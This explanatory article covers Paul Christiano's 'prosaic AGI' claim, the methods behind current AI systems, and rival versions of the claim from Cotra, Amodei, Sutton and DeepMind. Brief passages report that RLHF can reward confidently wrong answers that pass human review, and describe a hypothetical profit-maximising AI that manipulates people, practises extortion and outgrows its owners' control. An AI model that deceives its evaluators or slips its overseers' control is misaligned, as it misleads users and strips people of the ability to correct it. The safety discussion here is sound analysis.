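# Prosaic AGI: the claim that general AI needs no fundamentally new insight

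## How current AI systems are built, and the terms this subject uses

Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence built with existing techniques, without first making a fundamental discovery about how intelligence works. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" in November 2016, when no system came near that standard, and presented it as a case that safety researchers should plan for. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still disagree about whether known methods are enough to build AGI.

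Much of that disagreement depends on what the known methods are. The leading systems of 2026 are built in much the same way. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, adjust it with rewards, have it write out its working before it answers, and connect it to software that lets it act.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a transformed version of the sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges while deeper layers combine the edges into faces. The edge detector emerges as the weights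 change during training, without a programmer writing it.

The procedure that changes them is gradient descent. Engineers run some examples through the network and compute a *loss*, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. Then they calculate, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. That collection of slopes is the gradient. Finally they nudge each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With $\theta$ for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the whole rule is

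$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Training repeats this step a huge number of times. The rule isn't specific to language, pictures or proteins, so engineers can apply the same procedure to any of them by changing the data and the loss. Engineers choose the loss but not the mechanism the network learns, and they may be unable to tell from the weights how a finished network does a task, even when it does it very well.

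Most leading models use an arrangement of layers called the *transformer*. Its distinctive part is *attention*, a mechanism that computes how relevant each part of the input is to the others. For example, a pronoun at the end of a long paragraph may refer to a name at the start, and attention lets the network connect the two directly instead of passing information about the name through every word in between.

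### Pretraining

Developers begin with *pretraining*. They cut an enormous collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and train the network to predict each token from those before it. (Many models also train on images and sound.) For any stretch of text the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

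where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. If the network gave that token a probability of 1, the term is zero. If it gave the token almost no chance, the term is large.

Predicting the next word is a productive training task for two reasons. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Good prediction can also require real competence. To reliably put a high probability on the right token after prompts like "17 × 24 =", including calculations that never appeared in the training text, a network needs something that works like arithmetic.

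According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers call the calculation involved, and sometimes the chips that do it, *compute*.

The result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because some text consists of lists of questions.

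### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Developers use *post-training* to turn a base model into something useful. For part of this, they collect good examples of the behaviour they want and continue the prediction training on those. The rest is mostly *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Pretraining supplies a right answer at every token, whereas RL may supply only one number at the end of a long attempt, with no indication of which steps earned it.

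So a lot hangs on where the score comes from. For mathematics and code a computer can often supply it, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the program against tests. No such test exists for a tactful reply or a good summary. For these, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and its scores then serve as the reward for the main model. In the usual version the reward model assigns each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that

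$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if the gap is wide, the person will almost certainly prefer the one with the higher score. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper that showed the method working with deep networks. The weakness of RLHF is that it rewards answers that people approve of after looking at them, and a wrong answer can win approval if it seems right.

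### Chain of thought and computation at answer time

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for whatever the model writes next, so the model can build on its earlier work. A model that must answer at once can use only the calculation inside the network.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference a chain of thought makes with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each clue to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model with one listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose a coffee bean. Its reasoning was flawed, at one point treating evidence against the pencil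 and the candle as evidence for them, but it had listed the right candidate before it had to give an answer.

A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained by RL to write long chains of thought before answering. These models shift some computation from training to use, because a longer chain takes more computation for each question. Researchers call this extra computation *inference-time* or *test-time compute*, and it improves accuracy up to a point. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model named s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computation per answer. They also note that chains of thought sometimes wander or repeat themselves to no purpose. The practice is nonetheless now routine. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude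 Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

The written chain of thought doesn't contain all of a model's reasoning, and a model can do a fair amount without one. A common measure of ability is the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this for OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, with the chain of thought switched off, at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the test had few tasks that were hard enough for the model.

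### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An *agent* is a model run in a loop, where it repeatedly acts through tools and receives the results. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software that provides the tools, the memory and the loop. To fix a bug, for example, the model writes a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold executes the command and feeds the error message back to the model, which then writes a change to the code. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

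The model's weights normally don't change while the agent works. Whatever the agent finds out has to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once (a million tokens for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's table). Otherwise, the scaffold has to store the information and bring it back later.

Claims about what a model can do are often claims about the model and its scaffold together, because the scaffold can greatly affect the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with a more specialised layer that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

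### AGI, alignment and the current paradigm

Authors set different thresholds for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that drafts contracts and debugs software better than almost anyone but can't unload a dishwasher might meet DeepMind's threshold. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how much economically valuable work is physical.

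AGI is defined so loosely that people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, answered that even a perfect score on its puzzles would not prove AGI, because the puzzle worlds are closed and predictable and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The claim that we will get AGI without a new insight is therefore much bolder under some definitions of AGI than under others.

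*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and they read "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model learned in training and doesn't try to hide. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the model has the information that they are wrong. RLHF could reward this behavior. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it had no record that the line needed maintenance, they call that a mistake rather than misalignment. *Prosaic alignment* originally meant research on aligning prosaic AGI, and later also came to mean hands-on empirical work with existing models.

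*The current paradigm* refers to the methods companies now use to build frontier AI, but authors define it more broadly or narrowly to suit their arguments. Shah and colleagues interpret it broadly and concentrate on large general models that learn by gradient descent. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* reports that prominent sceptics think the field went wrong with the transformer and the language model. One of them, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning. If he turned out to be right, readers could say that the current paradigm had succeeded under the broad definition but failed under the narrow one.

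### The methods in order of date

The dates below show when each method became prominent, which can be well after someone first described it. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, dates neural networks to the 1950s and networks with several layers to 1967.

- About 2010, deep learning: networks with many layers learned their own features from raw data, at a scale that made them useful.
- 2016, deep RL with search: in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, neural networks proposed moves and judged positions while a search procedure looked ahead.
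- 2017, the transformer: attention connected distant parts of a text directly and made training on very large collections practical.
- 2020, large-scale pretraining: OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could take on a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.
- 2022, RLHF chatbots: training on human preferences turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT that follow instructions.
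- 2024, reasoning models: RL trained models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, to write long chains of thought before answering.
- 2025–2026, long-running agents: models with tools and scaffolds began to carry out hours of work from a single instruction.

In November 2016, the most famous AI system in the world was AlphaGo, which could only play Go. That March it had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, by four games to one. Other networks labelled photographs, transcribed speech or translated sentences, but each usually did only one of these jobs, and none could take an arbitrary request in plain English and return a working program. Ten years later, a single model routinely handles such requests. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, updated its chart on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information,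 reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models do less well on everyday work than on test tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard it sets for an employee.

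## What Christiano proposed in 2016

Christiano published his essay on prosaic AGI on 19 November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In most of it, he argues that safety researchers should study how to align AI built from existing techniques. The claim about AGI takes up only a few paragraphs and is loosely worded, though people still argue over the term ten years later. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) reprinted the essay as one of four posts on the problem that his approach to alignment tries to solve.

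### Three wordings of one criterion

Christiano thinks it conceivable that people will build AGI without discovering any "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" or turning up any "unknown unknowns". An unknown unknown is a fact or difficulty that nobody had thought to ask about, unlike the size of network that AGI needs, which researchers know they don't know. He describes prosaic AGI as AGI that can replicate human behaviour but doesn't involve "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works.

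Christiano uses "reveal" and "involve" interchangeably, and in many cases they agree. But building AGI could reveal an idea that nobody needed to know in order to build it. Suppose a company builds AGI by scaling up methods that everyone knows. Researchers then study the finished weights and discover a general principle of how minds form concepts, one that no psychologist or computer scientist had suspected. The AGI revealed a qualitatively new idea but didn't involve one, because its builders never used the principle. This is plausible because gradient descent regularly produces mechanisms that no engineer chose.

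"Unknown unknowns" can cover different cases from both of the other wordings. For example, current models are poor at learning on the job, and everyone in the field can name that gap. If somebody closed it with a deep new theory of how a mind adds knowledge without losing what it already has, the resulting AGI would depend on a fundamentally new idea, but nobody would have discovered an unknown unknown. If agents instead started to fail after a month of continuous work for a reason nobody foresaw, and an engineer traced the fault to the way the chips round off numbers, that would be an unknown unknown unrelated to the nature of intelligence.

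A forecaster asking whether known methods are enough needs the version with "involve". Christiano's own argument depends more on "reveal", because he was asking whether safety researchers could expect building AGI to teach them something that would make alignment easier. He didn't say how new an idea must be to count as "fundamentally" or "qualitatively" new, and most of the later disagreement is about that.

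Christiano's threshold for AGI, replicating human behaviour, differs from both OpenAI's economic test and DeepMind's comparison with skilled adults. It may also be higher than it needs to be for safety. In 2018 he thought it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

### The ingredients, and what became of them

Christiano thought it plausible that a large neural network could replicate fast human cognition, the kind that gives an answer at a glance. Developers could then couple the network to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention, which might make the system capable of human-level thought. They would train it with some variant of reinforcement learning (RL). He expected this to include some mixture of imitation learning (copying human examples), model-based RL (learning to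 predict how the world will respond, then planning with those predictions) and hierarchical RL (breaking a long task into subgoals that are each achieved with lower-level skills).

Here is how each ingredient compares with the systems of 2026:

- The large network for fast cognition is the closest match. Even with its written reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra can do tasks well beyond what anyone does at a glance.
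- Attention was an add-on to translation networks in 2016. A year later the transformer made it the core of the network, so developers no longer attach it from outside.
- Short-term memory corresponds to the context window.
- Long-term memory is the poorest match, because an agent keeps what it learns in saved notes and not in its weights.
- Imitation learning became pretraining, since predicting the next token of human writing is a way of copying people. Christiano listed it as a possible help to RL. Developers now do it first and add RL afterwards.
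- Model-based RL has no obvious counterpart in the standard recipe for a language model, which doesn't include a separately trained simulator of the world.
- Hierarchical RL has a loose counterpart in agents that write a plan and hand parts of it to other agents, although they do this in ordinary text.

The list does not include chain of thought, which now provides much of what Christiano expected from memory and attention, a way to turn fast cognition into slow, deliberate cognition.

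Christiano's phrase "some mixture" covered most of what deep RL researchers were trying in 2016, and a list that broad would have fitted many possible futures. It did exclude some approaches that today's leading systems don't rely on, such as hand-written rules for reasoning, detailed simulation of a brain and a new mathematical theory of intelligence. He also predicted, more narrowly, that developers would probably use RL to train any prosaic AGI that surpassed humans, because taking other methods past human level would require new ideas. The move from pretraining alone to reasoning models fits that prediction fairly well.

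### What developers would still learn

Christiano wrote that the builders of prosaic AGI would still learn which approach works, fill in many details of how to design and train powerful models, and collect experimental data. It would also be surprising that no new idea was needed. He thought that having such a system to work with might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but he didn't think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

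His reason was that alignment research wasn't held up by a lack of this information. Researchers could already sketch a program that might learn superhuman skills given enough computing power, but they couldn't sketch one that would also carry out people's wishes. RL could increase a reward that a computer calculates easily. Nobody knew how to replace that reward with what people actually want, and they wouldn't find out by learning which architecture or optimisation method had succeeded.

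He backed this up with a bound. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as which of several architectures succeeds, and the candidates have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ Researchers who must start now can bet on the likeliest one. With probability $\max_i p_i$ they have picked correctly and lost nothing, so for the first unit of effort

$$\text{expected speed-up from knowing in advance} \le \frac{1}{\max_i p_i}.$$

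If three candidate architectures have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, knowing in advance which one will succeed would at most double the expected value of the work. This is an average, and a team that bets on the wrong architecture may end up with almost nothing. The argument also assumes that researchers can name and work on the most likely candidate. Christiano had assumed something close to that when he ruled out unknown unknowns.

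Events have partly supported him. RLHF, which came out of alignment research, gave developers a substitute for the easily calculated reward without anyone having to build AGI first. But it produced general-purpose assistants only once developers applied it to pretrained language models, so what alignment researchers could do depended a good deal on which approach to capability worked.

RLHF still rewards whatever people approve of, so it didn't resolve the deeper difficulty. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said it wasn't clear to him that anyone had a long-term strategy for building increasingly capable aligned systems. He said the existing plans left some steps unresolved, in the hope that experience would show researchers what to do.

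### The 2016 probabilities

Christiano gave several figures in the essay, and they are easy to confuse because they are probabilities of different things.

| Figure | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | People will build AGI and it will be prosaic. He set no date. |
| "A significant chance", with no number | People will build broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, on the condition that prosaic AGI is possible. |
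| 10–20% | AGI will work in roughly the way Christiano called prosaic, as judged by a forecaster in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way it might work. |
| 20–40% | The same, if the 1990 forecaster had to guess only what *prosaic* AGI would look like. |

The 10% is a lower bound, since Christiano only had to show that prosaic AGI was too likely for safety researchers to neglect. He based it on two reasons: he saw no convincing argument that prosaic AGI was impossible, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required people to understand how to think. The second reason is much stronger, because a 30-year record is at least evidence about which kind of method tends to work better, while a lack of arguments against prosaic AGI leaves open how probable it is.

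Christiano gave the 1990 figures to show that AGI by these methods would not have been a bizarre guess a generation earlier. Researchers in 1990 already had neural networks trained by gradient descent and early forms of RL. But Christiano imagined this forecaster in 2016, when he knew how well deep learning had turned out, and it is hard to remove hindsight from such an exercise.

The two ranges also have an implication that he didn't spell out. If the methods in question would have counted as prosaic in 1990, then

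$$P(\text{these methods}) = P(\text{prosaic}) \times P(\text{these methods} \mid \text{prosaic}).$$

Dividing 10% by 20%, or 20% by 40%, gives $P(\text{prosaic}) = 50\%$, the imaginary forecaster's probability that AGI needs no new idea. Christiano committed himself only to a probability above 10%. The two figures are compatible, but they suggest that his best estimate could have been well above 10%.

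The 10-to-20-year window runs from November 2026 to November 2036. It has only just opened, and there is no agreement on whether any existing system is AGI. Even in 2036, the forecast would be hard to call wrong, because Christiano gave no number for "significant" and the forecast depends on prosaic AGI being possible.

### What the claim leaves open

Prosaic AGI doesn't have to be a language model. Reinforcement learning was at the centre of Christiano's list of ingredients, and he later expressed doubts about text prediction as a complete method. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he said that simply making GPT-4 bigger would probably be enough to replace people at cognitive work at some size, but that the size would be very large. He saw the amount of data as one problem and the quality of the training signal as probably a bigger one, because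 a model learns less from predicting the next word as it gets stronger.

He said long tasks pose a related difficulty, because a collection of text contains an enormous number of next words to learn from but far fewer examples of somebody spending a month in a job and learning how it works. In the worst case, he told Patel, the cost of training might rise in proportion to the length of the task.

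The claim also doesn't require scale alone to be enough, so a system can be prosaic even if it took years of difficult engineering. In 2016 Christiano imagined developers running known code with a lot of computing power and adjusting it extensively until it worked. In 2023 he said that anyone who scales a system up by five orders of magnitude should expect to make changes along the way. He distinguished this work from waiting an unknown length of time for the "new insight" that other people thought necessary.

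Christiano thought a prosaic AGI could be powerful and dangerous. His example in 2016 was an automated organisation that uses very powerful reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It makes cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but also influences government policy, manipulates people and practises extortion. Shareholders can benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward signal, and the law can restrain it as long as it remains fairly weak. He expected both conditions to fail as AI improved, and was pessimistic about how people would fare in a world of such organisations.

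He put the point more bluntly in 2019 in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a transcript from AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. He called prosaic AI "about as bad as things would have gotten" for alignment, because developers would rely on a lot of trial and error. But he also estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, and he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper beforehand. Two years later he put the expected loss at 10% to 20%.

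### Whether he changed his mind

Christiano's descriptions of prosaic AGI became less exact over time. In the 2019 conversation he talked about AI built with something like "an extrapolation of existing techniques", and AI Impacts summarised prosaic AI as AI that looks like current systems. But AI can look less and less like those systems as it changes, even without new ideas. A 2026 agent that writes out its reasoning and works for hours with tools looks little like the AI of 2019. Under the 2016 wording, that difference matters only if some step towards the agent needed a qualitatively new idea about intelligence.

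By 2019 his own research focused more narrowly still on learning methods that search over *policies* (rules for choosing what to do in each situation) to find one that works well in practice. He presented this as the case he was trying to align, not as a new definition. He thought such learning would probably play some part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too. When the interviewers asked what he would conclude if prosaic AI turned out not to be the route to AGI, he said his timelines would shift a lot, but he had no strong view on whether they would get longer or shorter.

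His forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive did change. In 2019 he said the past year had brought no big surprises, and that progress was consistent with AI arriving very quickly or taking a very long time. In December 2021 he told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that within 10 years AI would do most of what people do, much faster, and take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. In 2023 he told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture much of the sun's output. These probabilities are higher than the 2021 ones, even though the milestone is more demanding and the dates are slightly earlier. He described the 2023 numbers as several months old and pretty much made up, and said that reworking them on the spot might give 60% by 2040.

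These forecasts cover AI built by any method, so they don't directly update the 10% from 2016, which was about one method and had no date. In the 2023 interview, Christiano also considered a system with about five orders of magnitude more effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) than GPT-4. He gave roughly even odds that it would be smart enough to do people's cognitive work, and roughly even odds again that companies could use it without much further adaptation. Since he expected developers to get that far through engineering, his probability for prosaic AGI in 2023 must have been well above 10%.

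## Stronger and weaker forms of the claim

Christiano defined prosaic AGI as requiring no fundamentally new ideas, though it could still take years of engineering. Others who think known methods are enough have set different limits on how much those methods may change. Under the strictest version, developers would only need to add computing power. Under the loosest, they could replace nearly every algorithm they now use and still be working in the current paradigm. Developers kept changing their methods throughout the past ten years of steady progress, so that progress supports the loose version much better than the strict one.

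### Frozen methods

The strictest version claims that the methods of a given year would reach AGI if run with enough computation. Cotra (2020), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put probabilities on a similar claim in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI summarizes her definition of a transformative model as one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AGI would very probably meet this definition, though it isn't a definition of AGI.

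Cotra measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and took her estimates from biology. Epoch AI gives these central values and weights:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain computes from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| A network of roughly brain-like power, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| The same power, with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
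| A network of roughly brain-like power, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| A network of roughly brain-like power, long horizon (up to 32 years) | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| What all nervous systems computed over the course of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. The evolution figure comes from a short calculation. Cotra supposed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any one time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed $10^4$ operations a second. Over the $10^{16}$ seconds since the first neurons, that makes

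$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Cotra gave about a 90% chance that this amount of computation or less would be enough with 2020 methods. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. By her figures, its whole training run used less computation than evolution used in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. Engineers can also avoid some of the waste in natural selection, such as enormous populations and a noisy signal of fitness. She thought someone could defend a 25% chance of failure instead of her 10%, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

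The AlphaStar comparison is good evidence that training can take much less computation than evolution for skills that training already produces. It is weaker evidence about skills that no system clearly had in 2020, such as learning a new job quickly. Cotra thought it plausible that models lacked that skill only because they were too small.

She described two ways she could be wrong. Training might get stuck in bad local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though a far better setting exists elsewhere. Or her estimates might be too low. Only the first would refute the claim that 2020 methods are enough at *some* scale. Nobody can check whether training would get stuck at $10^{41}$ FLOP, since even Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, used only about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$.

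Researchers could scale up a recipe from 2020 and see whether its results stop improving, but that experiment becomes less attractive every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to pretraining help more at larger scale, so an unchanged recipe falls further behind newer ones as computation increases.

Cotra allowed for some new methods, because she counted optimisation techniques that researchers could design with a few years of effort. Her forecast also didn't need developers to keep using the methods of 2020, since it treated later algorithmic progress as a separate factor. She badly underestimated that progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it ran at 200% a year, against the 30% in her model. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 240 instead of about 4. The methods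 of 2020 may well be sufficient for AGI in principle, but nobody is going to build it with them.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lets developers change their methods but thinks the changes make little difference. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis from a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It says that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. He recalled listing seven:

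1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad a range it covers.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL.
6. and 7. Two items about normalisation or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down.

Pretraining has fitted this well. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, noted that the increase didn't run into the diminishing returns that many people expected. Researchers describe the pattern with a *scaling law*, in which the loss $L$ falls as a power of the computation $C$:

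$$L = aC^{-k}.$$

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives values of $k$ between 0.07 and 0.35 for different tasks. At those values, ten times the computation cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%.

Amodei thinks the scaling of RL is "just the same" as that of pretraining. His evidence is that a model's score on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of RL tasks. He also expects skills learned through RL to transfer more widely as the range of tasks grows, as happened with pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did. RL began with narrow tasks such as contest mathematics and has since moved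 to code and many others.

The RL half of the claim has much thinner support. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, the pretraining trends were public and covered many orders of magnitude, but there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Outsiders can look at the contest results that some companies have released, but for other tasks they have to rely on the word of Amodei, whose company depends on RL continuing to work. Contest mathematics is also the most favorable case for RL, because a computer can check the answers. Amodei said his little remaining fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

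The hypothesis would be refuted if results stopped improving while all seven factors kept growing, or if a technique not on the list achieved something that no feasible increase in the seven could match. The second test is hard to apply because "very much" is not quantified and the fifth item, an objective that scales, is broad. Finding such an objective might itself take a discovery, which Amodei could then count as one of his seven factors.

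Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a related difficulty about scaling in general. A flattening curve would easily refute the claim that loss follows a power law, but few people care about loss for its own sake. They care about the claim that new abilities appear as the loss falls. Its supporters don't predict which abilities will appear or when, so no particular result can contradict it.

Amodei is less open to that complaint than most, because he gives dates. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that AI would very probably do software engineering end to end within one or two years. If programmers are still doing much of that work by hand in 2028, his software prediction will have been wrong, though perhaps he will have misjudged the speed of progress and not the seven factors.

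### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei described his hypothesis as basically the same as the one in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton gives a history of four fields. In chess, researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, and a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that used features designed by researchers. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at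 first and later held the field back. He concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and let these find the rest.

This supports Amodei against anyone who thinks AGI needs hand-written concepts of space, objects or other minds, but not against someone who thinks it needs a better learning method. Sutton tells researchers what kind of method to look for but doesn't claim they have found it. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a network that has learned to predict human writing contains much of what people have discovered.

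Sutton is sceptical of language models. Patel, who had interviewed him, gave Amodei a tentative paraphrase of the objection: a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need specially built training environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, so perhaps developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people don't. He suggested that pretraining lies between human learning and human evolution, because a network starts from random weights and a brain doesn't. He guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter. So two people can fully accept the bitter lesson and still disagree about whether AGI needs a new insight.

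### Engineering without fundamentally new ideas

Christiano's version is weaker than Amodei's because it allows one architecture to succeed where another fails. If the transformer had turned out to be indispensable, that would be some evidence against Amodei's Big Blob hypothesis, but it would be consistent with Christiano's claim as long as the transformer was a better arrangement of parts that researchers already understood.

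The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on whether it is a prediction or a claim about sufficiency. Suppose the first AGI relies on a deep new theory of memory. That would refute the prediction that the first AGI would be prosaic, but known ideas could still have been enough, since another team might have built AGI without the theory a few years later. To refute the sufficiency claim, critics would have to show that every approach using known ideas fails. The same applies to the frozen-methods claim. Christiano's 2016 figure was a prediction, because it gave the probability that people would actually build prosaic AGI.

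### The current paradigm, as DeepMind defines it

The loosest of the four versions is the "current paradigm continuation" assumption that Shah and colleagues adopted in April 2025. They assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to increase AI capability for the foreseeable future. They define the paradigm as the approaches that build on three ideas:

- Scaling up computation and data is important.
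- Learning and search are the central mechanisms for turning computation and data into capability.
- Algorithmic innovations matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

Tools and scaffolds also count as part of the paradigm, so a developer who turns a chatbot into an agent hasn't left it.

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would prove them wrong. One is a wall, where progress slows to an indefinite crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. The other is a paradigm shift, where developers abandon current methods for something else. They make six claims, three against each. Against a wall:

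1. Computation, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI progress so far. The computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at those rates until 2030. The study they rely on looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a training step takes, and found that none of them ruled out a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.
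3. This growth will continue to produce more capable systems. They call the support for this reasonable and admit some uncertainty.

Against a paradigm shift:

4. Current methods have a head start in money and expertise that any rival would have to overcome.
5. While current methods keep delivering progress, companies have less reason to fund alternatives. The authors note a counterargument, which is that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive.
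6. No mature alternative shows comparable promise. They concede that this isn't decisive, because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts.

The third claim is the main argument against progress hitting a wall, and it is an extrapolation. The first is partly true by definition, because any new idea that gets better results from the same computation counts as algorithmic efficiency in the statistics, even if it is a fundamental discovery. Claims four and five, which are about what companies will pay for, are good reasons to expect developers to stay with learning and search. But a company can have good commercial reasons to stay with a method that will never reach AGI.

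### Whether the broadest version can fail

Here are the four versions together:

| Version | What developers may change | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen methods (Cotra, for 2020) | Compute, data and training environments, plus a few years' work on optimisation | The frozen recipe stops improving short of the goal, however much compute developers add |
| Big Blob of Compute (Amodei) | Any technique, though only seven factors make much difference | Progress stops while the seven factors grow, or a technique outside them proves decisive |
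| Prosaic AGI (Christiano) | Anything except fundamentally new ideas about intelligence | The builders of the first AGI needed such an idea |
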